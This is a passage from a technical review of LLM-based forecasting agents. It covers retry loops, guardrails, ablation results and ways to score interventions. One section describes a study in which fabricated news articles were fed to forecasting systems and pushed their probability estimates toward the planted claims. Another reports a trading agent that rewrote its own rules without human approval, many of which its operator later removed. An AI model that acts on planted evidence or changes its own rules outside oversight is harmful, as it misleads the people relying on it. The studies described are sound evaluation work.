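The experiment also doesn't measure how often rechecking spoils right answers, because the models rechecked only wrong ones. In practice, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. The simple request fixed 45 of GPT-3.5's mistakes, so it would have lowered overall accuracy if it had also spoiled more than 45 of the 332 right answers, or about 14%. DeepSeek-Chat fixed five mistakes, so spoiling five of its 470 right answers, just over 1%, would have canceled the gain. Retries therefore have to be more selective when the first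 answer is usually right.

Outside evidence can make retries safer. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several correction methods across a range of models. One method, Reflexion, has the model reflect on its previous attempt and try again. The table shows how two versions of Reflexion changed average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with external tools |
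|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | −11.2 | +7.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | −16.1 | +2.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +0.7 | +8.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | −18.8 | +3.4 |
| AQUA (reasoning) | −12.9 | +7.0 |
| MATH (harder math) | −10.1 | +6.2 |

Self-correction can improve accuracy without tools. Self-Refine, which relies only on the model's own feedback, improved average accuracy on all six tasks. Reflexion without tools sometimes reduces accuracy, but in a separate cost test on 150 MATH problems it scored 72.8%, compared with 68.5% for a plain prompt.

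Tie and colleagues also measured how often two methods fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult tasks. The method that relied on the model's own knowledge fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. The method that looked up evidence fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. If these rates stayed constant, the formula from Yang and colleagues would put the limits on accuracy at about 84% and 91%. In both cases a is close to 0.5, so two rounds would close about three-quarters of the gap between the starting accuracy and the limit.

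The yield agent's trajectory check falls between rereading and outside evidence. It is a fixed formula, so its result does not depend on the language model's assessment of its own work, but it uses the same recent yields that the agent has already been given. New evidence might be a flower count or a farm's report of frost damage.

The way the software presents a failed check may matter too. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, studied models that had gone wrong partway through a math problem. They cut off the faulty part and added a short instruction, such as to solve the problem a different way. The instruction had little effect when they placed it inside the model's own unfinished answer, but the models recovered much more often when the same words appeared as a new message from the user. Developers of forecasting agents could test whether reporting a failed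 check in a separate message works better.

### Retry loops in other forecasting systems

*AlphaCast* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model revises a baseline forecast and then reviews the result. The baseline averages the forecasts of the models that performed best on similar past data. In the review, called reflection, the language model checks the forecast and its explanation against the available data and a set of rules about the subject. If it finds a problem, the system revises the forecast, for at most two rounds.

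In one example, the system forecast a river's flow after rain. The first revision put peaks in the flow at almost the same time as the rainfall. Under the rules, water takes time to reach a river, so the reflection step moved the peaks later. This check could improve the forecast because it drew on knowledge that the first revision had not used properly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system, using GPT-5, with and without reflection. The table gives the mean squared error.

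| Data | Baseline forecast | Agent without reflection | Agent with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices, Belgium | 606.53 | 551.30 | 536.45 |
| Electricity prices, France | 797.26 | 741.35 | 721.02 |
| Electricity prices, Germany | 219.87 | 235.56 | 193.83 |
| Electricity prices, eastern US (PJM) | 28.99 | 25.87 | 25.15 |
| Solar power | 17.96 | 40.18 | 13.29 |
| Transformer data, hourly | 7.94 | 10.95 | 7.64 |
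| Transformer data, every 15 minutes | 2.44 | 4.01 | 2.41 |
| River flow | 5.42 | 6.02 | 4.77 |

Reflection reduced the error on all eight datasets, by 3% to 67%. Without it, the agent's revisions were worse than the baseline on five. The largest difference was for solar power, where the revisions made without reflection had more than twice the baseline's error.

This test is good evidence that reviewing a forecast can help, but it does not show how many rounds are useful, because it removed the whole reflection step. The benefit could come entirely from the first round. The baseline is an average of several models, yet on five datasets its figures are unexpectedly identical to those of a single forecasting model elsewhere in the paper. The comparison between the two versions of the agent does not depend on those figures.

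In *CastFlow*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) divide the work between two language models. Grok 4, a large model, plans which tools to run. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that they trained for forecasting, revises a baseline that combines several forecasting models. Software first checks that the output has the right number of valid values. Grok 4 then judges whether the forecast fits the evidence from the tools, such as the recent trend. If the forecast fails, the system uses Grok 4's feedback to plan again and make a new forecast, up to a set number of retries.

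Grok 4 does not have access to the actual future values, so its approval does not guarantee accuracy. The reinforcement learning stage of Qwen3-4B's training rewarded forecasts for being close to the actual values and for beating the baseline, not for Grok 4's approval. A forecast that Grok 4 would reject could therefore still earn a high reward, and rejected forecasts may sometimes be better than the baseline.

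### Which attempt to keep

When an agent reaches its cap without an acceptable forecast, the software has to choose from the baseline and the attempts so far. The systems discussed here differ in how they choose.

| System | Cap | What the software keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Yield agent | Ten passes and two adjustments | The last correction |
| AlphaCast | One retry for output in the wrong format | The baseline |
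| CastFlow | A set number of retries | A correctly formatted attempt, or the baseline if there is none |
| Math method of Jeon and colleagues, stricter version | Three rounds | The attempt with the highest score |

AlphaCast's rule covers only unusable output. The description of its loop does not specify what happens to a usable forecast that still fails the review after two rounds. The yield agent's rule also has a gap, because it applies only when there is a correction to keep. In about three of the 233 strawberry forecasts that Beddows and colleagues tallied, the agent never called the correction tool, and the software presumably used the baseline.

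Keeping the last attempt is simple, but the last is not necessarily the best. Return to the plot with a baseline of 2,700 kg and an accepted range of 349 to 832 kg. Suppose the language model changes the blend weight in the wrong direction, from 0.8 to 0.6, and then tries 0.7. The three forecasts are 868, 1,326 and 1,097 kg, and all of them fail. If the plot then yields 410 kg, the choices compare as follows:

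| Choice | Forecast (kg) | Error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Last attempt | 1,097 | 687 |
| Attempt closest to the accepted range | 868 | 458 |
| Baseline | 2,700 | 2,290 |

Returning to the baseline is the worst choice here because the baseline is so far off. Pan and colleagues give a formula for when a correction beats the baseline. For a single number, let d be the agent's correction and e the perfect correction. The agent's correction changes the squared error by d² − 2de, so it helps exactly when it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of e.

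If the baseline forecast is 900 kg and the actual yield is 410 kg, the perfect correction is −490 kg, and any cut of less than 980 kg reduces the error, even a cut to zero. If the actual yield is 850 kg, the perfect correction is only −50 kg, and any forecast below 800 kg is worse than the baseline.

Keeping the best-scoring attempt works only if the score predicts accuracy. Jeon and colleagues trained a small network on 2,874 math solutions labeled right or wrong. Given one right and one wrong solution, the network scored the right one higher about 96% of the time. They then ran up to three correction rounds with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on six sets of math problems. One version of the loop accepted a new solution only if it scored higher than the old one, while the other always kept the latest.

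Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the stricter version did better with both models. Further rounds did not improve the stricter version and sometimes slightly reduced its accuracy. The version that kept the latest solution continued to improve with Qwen3-4B, but with Qwen3-8B it peaked in the second round and declined slightly in the third. A good score can thus prevent some bad replacements but also block useful ones.

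A forecasting system could learn a similar score from its own past corrections, since the actual yield is known within weeks. Distance from the accepted range is a weaker substitute because, after the frost, it would rank 120 kg above the correct forecast of 90 kg. Whatever score the developers use, the software should also score the baseline and keep an agent's correction only if the correction scores better.

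## Measured effects of the guardrails on accuracy

Beddows and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether guardrails improve accuracy, because they ran the yield agent with individual tools switched off. The table gives their overall results, the MAE with and without the agent, as a reference point for those tests. The errors are normalized, so only their relative sizes matter.

| Baseline model | Crop | No agent | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | LLaVA 13B |
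|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Strawberry | 0.0131 | 0.0105 | 0.0111 | 0.0124 |
| Moirai2 | Strawberry | 0.0161 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0152 |
| Random Forest | Strawberry | 0.0153 | 0.0110 | 0.0132 | 0.0147 |
| XGBoost | Corn | 0.0244 | 0.0235 | 0.0239 | 0.0257 |
| Moirai2 | Corn | 0.0500 | 0.0379 | 0.0427 | 0.0487 |
| Random Forest | Corn | 0.0265 | 0.0236 | 0.0259 | 0.0292 |

With Llama as the agent, the MAE fell in all six rows, by 4% to 28%. For XGBoost on strawberry, the MAE fell by 20% and the MASE by 56%, from 3.93 to 1.75. The larger fall in the MASE suggests that the agent helped most on plots with small yields or long off-seasons, where the naive forecast has a small error.

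Guardrails are mainly meant to prevent large errors, which affect the RMSE most. For XGBoost on strawberry, the RMSE fell by only 8%, from 0.0433 to 0.0399. For Random Forest on corn, it rose from 0.0646 to 0.0654 even though the MAE fell by 11%, so some large errors must have grown despite the guardrails.

### How often the agent called each tool

Beddows and colleagues counted Llama's tool calls in 233 strawberry forecasts that they describe as non-trivial, out of 2,193. The baseline model was XGBoost.

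| Tool | Share of forecasts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Bias learning | 99.6% | 232 |
| Phase detection | 99.6% | 232 |
| Search for similar plots | 84.1% | 196 |
| Range check | 73.0% | 170 |
| Correction | 98.7% | 230 |
| Verifier | 98.7% | 230 |
| Trajectory check | 67.8% | 158 |
| Retry | 19.7% | 46 |

These figures don't measure how often a guardrail changed a forecast. The range check ran on about 170 forecasts, but it could have clamped all of them or none. The agent is supposed to retry only after a failed trajectory check. It retried about 46 of the 158 forecasts it checked, so the check presumably failed for about 29% of them. The paper does not report whether the retries improved those forecasts.

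### Removing one tool at a time

The next table shows the error after removing each tool, again with XGBoost and Llama.

| Tool removed | Strawberry MAE | Strawberry RMSE | Strawberry MASE | Corn MAE | Corn RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full system) | 0.0105 | 0.0399 | 1.75 | 0.0235 | 0.0714 |
| Range check | 0.0105 | 0.0392 | 1.75 | 0.0240 | 0.0744 |
| Verifier | 0.0109 | 0.0389 | 2.34 | 0.0242 | 0.0727 |
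| Trajectory check and retry | 0.0100 | 0.0387 | 1.65 | 0.0252 | 0.0750 |
| Bias learning | 0.0101 | 0.0388 | 1.69 | 0.0246 | 0.0746 |
| Search for similar plots | 0.0103 | 0.0390 | 1.66 | 0.0236 | 0.0721 |
| Phase detection | 0.0222 | 0.0895 | 4.92 | 0.0356 | 0.1261 |
| All (no agent) | 0.0131 | 0.0433 | 3.93 | 0.0244 | 0.0721 |

Removing the range check made no difference to the strawberry MAE and raised the corn MAE by 2%.

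Removing the verifier raised the strawberry MASE by 34% but lowered the RMSE by 2.5%. These results are consistent with the verifier mostly removing small leftover forecasts in the off-season. If it had been blocking a few disastrous corrections, the RMSE should have risen sharply without it. There may have been few extreme corrections for it to block.

The trajectory check made the strawberry forecasts less accurate and the corn forecasts more accurate. Removing it and the retries it triggers lowered the strawberry MAE by 5% but raised the corn MAE by 7%, to 0.0252. The unedited baseline had a corn MAE of 0.0244, so the agent's edits improved the corn forecasts only when the check was in place.

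Most of these differences are too small to interpret with confidence. Removing any one of the first five tools gave a strawberry RMSE between 0.0387 and 0.0392, below the full system's 0.0399. Five tools with such different functions are unlikely to all reduce accuracy by about the same small amount. More likely, the full system had a slightly unlucky run, since a language model can choose different tools each time.

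Beddows and colleagues also say that noise explains the cases where a reduced system beat the full one. But if the 0.0005 improvement from removing the trajectory check is noise, the 0.0004 loss from removing the verifier could be too. The verifier's effect on the strawberry MASE is much larger, and so is the effect of phase detection on every measure.

### Using one tool at a time

The researchers also ran the reverse test, enabling one tool "in isolation".

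| Only tool enabled | Strawberry MAE | Strawberry RMSE | Strawberry MASE | Corn MAE | Corn RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase detection | 0.0101 | 0.0389 | 2.01 | 0.0275 | 0.0805 |
| Bias learning | 0.0231 | 0.0891 | 4.95 | 0.0377 | 0.1335 |
| Range check | 0.0125 | 0.0413 | 3.75 | 0.0240 | 0.0701 |
| Verifier | 0.0129 | 0.0421 | 3.83 | 0.0241 | 0.0716 |
| Trajectory check | 0.0129 | 0.0421 | 3.83 | 0.0244 | 0.0721 |
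| Search for similar plots | 0.0129 | 0.0421 | 3.83 | 0.0244 | 0.0721 |

On corn, the range check lowered the MAE from 0.0244 to 0.0240, nearly half of the full system's improvement, and its RMSE of 0.0701 was the lowest in either set of tests.

On strawberry, the verifier alone had the same error as the search for similar plots, which cannot change a forecast by itself. This is surprising, because the dormant-season override should remove false bursts of fruit even if the agent has not edited the forecast. This may be because the override relies on the phase-detection tool to know when a plot is dormant.

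Phase detection alone matched the full system's MAE on strawberry, but on corn it was 13% worse than using no agent. Adding the other tools lowered the corn MAE from 0.0275 to 0.0235. This is the best sign in the data that guardrails can compensate for a flawed correction method, though the added tools also included bias learning, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Guardrails without phase detection

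The most telling result comes from the run with every guardrail on but phase detection off. The strawberry MAE was 0.0222, which is 69% higher than with no agent at all, and the RMSE was more than double that of the unedited baseline. On corn, the MAE was 46% higher than with no agent. (The paper's text puts the increases over the full system at 72.0% and 45.7%, but its own tables give 111% and 51%.)

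Bias learning probably caused most of this damage, since using it alone gave a similar strawberry MAE of 0.0231. The verifier was apparently off when the researchers tested bias learning, because it has its own row in the single-tool test, but the paper never states this. If so, comparing the two runs gives a rough idea of how much harm the guardrails prevented.

| Crop | Error added by bias learning alone | Error added with guardrails on | Share prevented |
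|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 0.0100 | 0.0091 | 9% |
| Corn | 0.0133 | 0.0112 | 16% |

These shares are small and, without repeat runs, could be partly noise. The strawberry RMSE was slightly higher with the guardrails on. If the verifier was on in both runs, the comparison measures only the effect of the other checks, and the verifier failed to stop the damage twice.

The system's design suggests why the guardrails had so little effect. Without phase detection, no blend turns off the bias multiplier, so a multiplier learned while yields were climbing can keep inflating forecasts after the peak. The range check runs too early to catch this, and the verifier accepts any change that resembles an ordinary weekly change in yield. The trajectory check may catch the error, but a retry works by blending the baseline with a phase estimate, which is unavailable without phase detection.

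### The same guardrails with a weaker model

LLaVA 13B had the same tools and guardrails as Llama but increased the corn forecast error for two of the three baseline models. The MAE rose by 5% and the RMSE by 11% with XGBoost, and by 10% and 18% with Random Forest. The RMSE rose more than the MAE in both cases, so LLaVA's corrections added some large errors that the guardrails did not stop. The Moirai2 forecasts improved by about 3%.

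LLaVA caused this loss of accuracy without writing any forecast values itself. It may have skipped phase detection, which would produce errors like those in the ablation. It may also have wrongly classified the corn data as continuous, which would make the phase estimates useless. Beddows and colleagues report tool-call rates only for Llama, so both explanations are hard to check. They also ran the ablations only with Llama, so the effect of the guardrails on the weakest model is unknown.

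The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends removing or replacing the language model while keeping the surrounding software fixed. Beddows and colleagues replaced the model but did not remove it. A further test would be to run the tools in a fixed order without a language model. Llama already used phase detection, bias learning and the correction tool on almost every forecast, so a fixed sequence might do about as well. If it did, developers could avoid the cost of the agent and the risk of a skipped check.

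All these results come from small models released in 2024 or earlier, tested on two crops for one season each. The paper reports no repeat runs or error bars. It also doesn't report how often a clamp or override changed a forecast, or how often the change was right.

### Intervention counts in other systems

No forecasting study published by early December 2026 appears to report such counts. *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reports related figures for a language model that revises another model's baseline forecasts. On data unlike its training data, the language model left the baseline unchanged in 23.11% of cases after one stage of training and 17.45% after the next. These figures reflect the language model's own output, not the effect of a guardrail.

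*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) counts interventions in a different field. It tests language models that divide web traffic among servers, some of which are faulty. At each step, the model can change a server's weight, which sets its share of the traffic, or take a server out of service. The software allows at most three actions and one removal per step, and it clamps any change in weight to 50 points. It logs both the model's plan and the plan it carries out.

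The guardrails acted on 194 of 11,889 steps, or 1.63%. They clamped a weight change on 120 steps and blocked extra removals on 62. Some small models had much higher rates, up to 5.2%, but a model with 30 billion parameters also reached 4.0%. Two accurate models never triggered a guardrail. The smallest model didn't either, but it never took a server out of service, so a count of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model performs well.

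The researchers credit the limit on removals with preventing disasters, but they did not score the actions it blocked. The limit took effect only in setups with two or three faulty servers, where removing two at once could have been correct. In the largest setup, 96% of the servers that the models removed were faulty. The limit may therefore have delayed some good repairs. The researchers knew which servers were faulty, so they could check this in their logs.

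Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, gives another reason not to judge an agent by how rarely its guardrails act. The paper describes a trading agent that revises its own trading rules, tested with simulated money. Over five weeks, the agent made 56 revisions without human approval, and the software checks rejected none of them. But the human operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, typically after about eight days. The operator may have removed some of them for other reasons, so the removals don't prove that the rules were bad.

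*Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers can estimate a guardrail's error rates only from cases where they know the right answer. Forecasting makes this easier because the actual value eventually becomes known.

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tests a gate that restricts when a reviewing language model may overrule a proposal, though the proposals were not forecasts. A Qwen model reviewed 96 correct proposals and 96 that broke a rule. The gate stopped the reviewer from spoiling eight correct proposals but also blocked two good repairs.

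A formula in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) converts such counts into a change in accuracy:

gain from the gate = (harmful changes blocked − helpful changes blocked) / number of cases

For the Qwen reviewer, the formula gives (8 − 2) / 192, a gain of 3.1 percentage points over accepting every change. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 6.25 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain even with 192 cases. A gate can show a gain on this measure and still leave the system less accurate than it would be with no revisions.

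### A test that scores each intervention

Developers of a forecasting agent can collect this evidence by keeping the log described earlier, with the baseline, proposed and final values, for every forecast and not just for overrides. Once the actual value is known, two subtractions separate the agent's effect from the guardrails' effect:

agent's effect = |baseline − actual| − |proposed − actual|

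guardrails' effect = |proposed − actual| − |final − actual|

A positive number means the step reduced the error. The two effects add up to the total improvement over the baseline. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, recommend the same kind of comparison between successive stages of a sales forecast and call it "forecast value added".

The table applies the formulas to four invented strawberry forecasts, in kg. In the first, the agent misplaces a decimal point and the software restores the baseline forecast. In the second, the agent correctly reacts to a frost, but the software again restores the baseline. In the third, the software lowers the agent's value to a limit of 700 kg, and in the fourth it leaves the agent's value unchanged.

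| Baseline | Proposed | Final | Actual | Agent's effect | Guardrails' effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,000 | 500 | 450 | −4,500 | +4,500 |
| 600 | 100 | 600 | 120 | +460 | −460 |
| 300 | 900 | 700 | 650 | +100 | +200 |
| 400 | 480 | 480 | 410 | −60 | 0 |

In total, the agent added 4,000 kg of error and the guardrails removed 4,240 kg, so the final forecasts had 240 kg less error than the baselines. But without the case of the decimal mistake, the guardrails would have increased the error by 260 kg. A report on such a test should therefore give the number of helpful and harmful interventions as well as the total effect. It should also count bad corrections that the guardrails missed, like the one in the last row.

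Some forecasting agents already have part of this system. The ticket-sales agent of Liao and colleagues compares both the baseline and the revised forecast with actual sales. Its log would also need to include the edits that the software rejected. Once the outcome is known, Kwon and colleagues' system compares the error with and without each correction, and stores only the corrections that would have reduced the error.

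The yield agent's range clamp takes effect before the correction is complete, so there is no proposed value to log. The software can calculate one by rerunning the correction formula without the clamp, which requires no call to the language model. For retries, the first attempt serves as the proposed value and the last as the final value.

This scoring misses any effect on later forecasts. For example, an override can change the advice that the yield agent writes for itself, which can affect its choices for the rest of the season. To measure this, developers would have to rerun the whole season several times with the guardrail on and several times with it off. Xie, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting*, average their main results over three runs. Their system corrects forecasts without a language model, but it also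 limits the size of corrections and can fall back on the baseline.

Xie and colleagues also report the non-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the corrected forecasts are no worse than the baseline. Ties count as successes, which can make a bad agent look safe. An agent that changed only 233 of 2,193 forecasts and made half of those worse would still have a non-degradation rate of about 95%. For an agent that leaves most forecasts alone, the rate is more useful when calculated only for the forecasts it changed.

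The number of interventions limits the precision of such a test. If a guardrail acts on 2% of 2,193 forecasts, it produces about 44 cases to score. Even if these were independent, the estimated share of helpful interventions would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing this to 10 points takes roughly 100 independent cases. Interventions on neighboring plots in the same week often share a cause, so more than 100 are needed in practice. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend calculating the uncertainty by resampling blocks of forecasts made at the same time, which accounts for shocks that affect many series at once.

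*CastClaw* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tests each proposed correction rule on earlier periods before using it, which gives developers an early indication of how the rule affects accuracy. In one electricity-price example, the rule would have raised the mean squared error from 0.001392 to 0.003090, so the software rejected it and kept the baseline.

A developer could also collect more cases by setting a tighter limit that only logs a warning and the value an override would have used. The agent's forecast stays in use, and once the actual yield is known, the developer can see which value was closer.

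## Wrong revisions that pass the numerical checks

A range limit catches only large errors. Suppose the baseline forecast is 100, the permitted range is 50 to 190, and the actual value is 105. An agent that lowers the forecast to 80 raises the error from 5 to 25, but the limit doesn't block the revision because 80 is inside the range. Only a revised forecast between 100 and 110 would have been at least as accurate as the baseline, and those values make up about 7% of the permitted range.

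A tighter range would catch this mistake. With a limit of 10% either way, the software would raise the 80 to 90. But that limit would also block large revisions that are correct, such as halving a forecast before a holiday.

Ordinary-sized mistakes also add up if the agent repeats them. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B on a classic inventory problem, in which a seller must choose how much to order before knowing demand. The models tended to adjust their orders toward recent demand, more than people do. Giving them the formula for the best order did not remove their biases, although GPT-4o came close to the best orders overall. These models are old now, but they show the kind of error that range limits miss.

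Suppose weekly sales vary randomly around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. A baseline that always forecasts 100 has a mean squared error of 10² = 100. If an agent adds half of last week's deviation to each forecast, the mean squared error rises to 100 × (1 + 0.5²) = 125. The typical revision is only about 5 units, too small to trigger any sensible range limit. Revisions like these probably caused the yield agent's worst results, since its error rose well above the baseline's with every guardrail switched on.

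### Wrong direction, unnecessary adjustment and missed reversal

Kwon and colleagues looked at where their system, JudgeCast, went wrong on hourly electricity prices in PJM, a US power market. Overall, it did well on these data. The language model, GPT-5 mini, used forecasts of electricity demand and up to five similar past cases to adjust the baseline, and lowered its mean squared error by 29%. The failures were of three types:

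- **Wrong direction.** The agent raised a forecast that was already too high, or lowered one that was too low. This was more likely when the demand forecasts were only slightly unusual.
- **Unnecessary adjustment.** The baseline was already close to the actual price, and the adjustment moved the forecast away from it.
- **Missed reversal.** The baseline was too low for part of the day and too high for the rest, but the agent adjusted it mostly in one direction.

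A missed reversal can be hard to see in an average error. Suppose the baseline is 5 too low for the first 12 hours and 5 too high for the next 12, and the agent adds 5 throughout. The error is then zero in the first half and 10 in the second, so the MAE is still 5, but the RMSE rises from 5 to about 7.1.

Kwon and colleagues do not report how often each type occurred, but they do report that similar past cases generally supported the wrong-direction and unnecessary adjustments, so a reviewer who checked the agent's evidence would probably have approved them. The one warning sign for wrong-direction errors was that the similar past cases were less consistent about which way to adjust. Software could therefore shrink a correction when, say, only three of the five past cases support its direction. The unnecessary adjustments had no warning sign, because nothing available at the time showed that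 the baseline would be unusually accurate.

Showing the language model the baseline's errors did not always lead to a better forecast. Once the actual prices are available, the system shows the model those errors and asks for four alternative judgments of how each outside factor affected the price. It then has the model turn these four judgments and the original one into numerical adjustments, this time without seeing the errors. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the electricity market, none of the five adjustments beat the baseline.

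Past success is also an unreliable guide to new revisions. One version of the system stored only the agent's own past judgments and adjustments that had improved a forecast. On daily retail sales, its mean squared error was 59% higher than the baseline's. The full system, which also stored better alternatives found in hindsight, had an error 29% lower than the baseline's.

### Correct explanations with wrong numbers

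A language model can also understand the situation and still get the number wrong. Ashok and colleagues, who developed the CorDP prompting method, call this the "Execution Gap". They asked models to explain how a text should affect a forecast and then to write the forecast. Three language models judged each explanation against a reference answer that human reviewers had checked. On a sample of 60 explanations, each judge agreed with the human majority at least 91% of the time.

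A forecast made with the text counted as improved if its error in the affected period was at most half that of the same model's forecast without the text. A correct explanation without such an improvement counted as an Execution Gap.

Models with more than 14 billion parameters explained the effect correctly in about 85% of tasks, while those with fewer than 7 billion did so in 15% to 45%. The gap affected 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the model's size and the improvement required. Small models mostly failed earlier, when explaining the effect.

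The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each explained the effect correctly and improved the forecast in 75% of tasks. Their Execution Gap was between 10% and 35%, depending on whether the required improvement was set low (30%) or high (80%). These figures are approximate because the test seems to have used only 20 tasks, so each task counts for 5 percentage points. In some of the tasks counted as failures, the models did improve the forecast, but by less than the required amount.

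No wrong explanation led to an improved forecast, so checking explanations helps find bad revisions. But a reviewer who reads only the explanation will approve every case of the Execution Gap. Asking for an explanation also did not make the forecasts more accurate, as GPT-5.2's error was 0.271 without one and 0.272 with one. An agent that must give a reason for each edit, like the one at Trip.com, is easier to audit but not necessarily more accurate.

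Software can prevent some wrong revisions by doing the arithmetic, as when the ticket-sales agent chooses a multiplier and a range of dates and the software applies them. Having to choose these values also forces the agent to be specific. About a third of the wrong explanations lacked an exact quantity, with wording such as "significantly higher" where the text implied four times the usual value.

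Newer models still have trouble turning correct information into numbers. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models a structured description of what would actually happen, including the overall trend, the exact minimum and maximum, and the timing of unusual changes. They chose 10,000 cases that were difficult for leading forecasting models. The table shows the error relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season's values and scores 1.

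| Method | Short forecasts | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 (forecasting model), past data only | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, past data only | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with the description | 0.538 | 1.077 | 1.147 | 0.781 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, past data only | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the description | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 | 0.565 |
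| MoiraiAgent with the description | 0.398 | 0.623 | 0.603 | 0.497 |

The description cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall error by about 41% and Claude Opus 4.8's by about 30%. But on medium and long forecasts, Opus still did worse than the seasonal naive method, even though it had been told the exact range of the future values. No real range clamp could have better limits, so knowing the right range is not enough to produce a good forecast.

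MoiraiAgent combines GPT-5.6 Sol with a forecasting model and tools for running code. Its advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol alone grew from 5% on short forecasts to 23% on long ones. This suggests that language models should leave more of the numerical work to other software as the forecast gets longer.

### Misleading evidence

Real forecasting agents rarely have a verified description of the future. They have to find their own evidence, and some of it will be incomplete, irrelevant or false. *Dr-CiK* (2026) measures part of the resulting loss of accuracy. Correct supporting text cut a Gemini-based forecaster's error roughly in half compared with using no text. Evidence gathered by an AI research agent achieved only about half of that reduction, leaving the error at about 75% of its no-text level.

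True evidence can mislead an agent too. *World2TS* (2026) pairs past data with descriptions of real events, which improved the forecasts in most of its comparisons. In one energy example, storm-related power cuts plausibly explained a recent fall in demand. The language model assumed the cuts would continue, and its forecast had an MAE 93.1% higher than that of a forecast based on the numbers alone. The storm was real and demand normally falls during power cuts, so a fact check or a range limit might not have caught the mistake.

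False evidence can change forecasts substantially. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added fabricated news articles to the material available to three forecasting systems built on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The systems estimated the probability of 500 events whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Adding five articles per question moved the average probability by 0.13 to 0.22 in the direction the articles supported.

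Those figures already exclude the effect of adding more text. As a placebo, the researchers added five balanced articles on the same topic, which raised the average probability by 0.03 to 0.07. They also ran one system twice with no added articles to measure random noise. Its probabilities changed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of its forecasts crossed the 50% line by chance. Such noise moves forecasts in both directions, while the fabricated articles moved them consistently in one direction.

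When the articles argued against the original forecast, the Brier score of the most accurate system rose from 0.18 to 0.37. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Only 15% of the events happened, so always answering 15% would have scored about 0.13. The systems were therefore weak even before the researchers added anything, and stronger models may be harder to mislead.

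These systems forecast yes-or-no events, but the same problem could affect a numerical revision. Suppose a strike would halve daily ticket sales from a baseline of 1,000. An agent that puts the chance of a strike at 15% would forecast 925. If false reports raise its estimate to 35%, the forecast falls to 825, a cut small enough to pass almost any range limit.

The systems gave an article the same weight whether its label named a major news agency or an obscure website. The software around the model therefore needs to check sources, and it needs to verify where each article came from, since anyone can copy a publisher's name.

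Errors in numerical data can be just as harmful. Kwon and colleagues shifted one input, the forecast of electricity demand in the Nordic market, by 12 hours. The mean squared error of a forecasting model that used the input directly rose from 15.9 to 25.0, while JudgeCast's rose from 19.7 to 21.5. The baseline, which did not use the input, had an error of 25.1. JudgeCast judges each input separately, and it judged the shifted forecast to have no effect more often than the original. A sudden fault would probably do more damage, because JudgeCast's memory also came from data with the same shift, which gave it a chance to learn that the input was unreliable.

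Corrupted history can also move the limits. Suppose a plot yielded 500 kg last week, but the farm entered only 250 kg. With the percentiles from the earlier range-clamp example (P10 of −0.30 and P90 of +0.40), the highest forecast that passes the yield agent's range check falls from 950 to 475 kg. A correct baseline of 500 kg now fails the check, and the clamp replaces it with 250 × 1.40 = 350 kg. The correction ratio is 350 / 500 = 0.7, well within the verifier's example limits, so the verifier approves the error that the clamp introduced.

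### Language models as plausibility judges

One proposed remedy is to have a second language model judge whether a forecast looks plausible. It could notice a missing holiday or a strange pattern that fixed limits would miss. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Amazon by showing language models a plot of past data and a forecast, and asking whether the forecast was reasonable.

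The first test used 500 plots of artificial data. In half, the "forecast" was the true continuation of the series. In the other half, the researchers had shifted that continuation up or down, changed its trend, stretched or compressed its cycles, or added spikes. They discarded the mildest quarter of the altered forecasts so that the errors would be easy to see. An expert judged the same plots for comparison.

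The results are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged forecasts that really are bad, and recall is the share of bad forecasts that the judge flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Bhan and colleagues calculated this score separately for the bad and good forecasts, then took a weighted average. In a test that mixed all four types of error, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.88 and the human expert scored 0.97. With 250 good and 250 bad forecasts, a score of 0.88 could mean that the model missed 30 bad forecasts and wrongly flagged 30 good ones. The expert's score would then correspond to about seven or eight mistakes of each kind.

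The models were best at spotting a wrong trend, with F1 scores above 0.9, and were fairly good at spotting shifts and spikes. They had trouble with stretched or compressed cycles, which the expert found easy.

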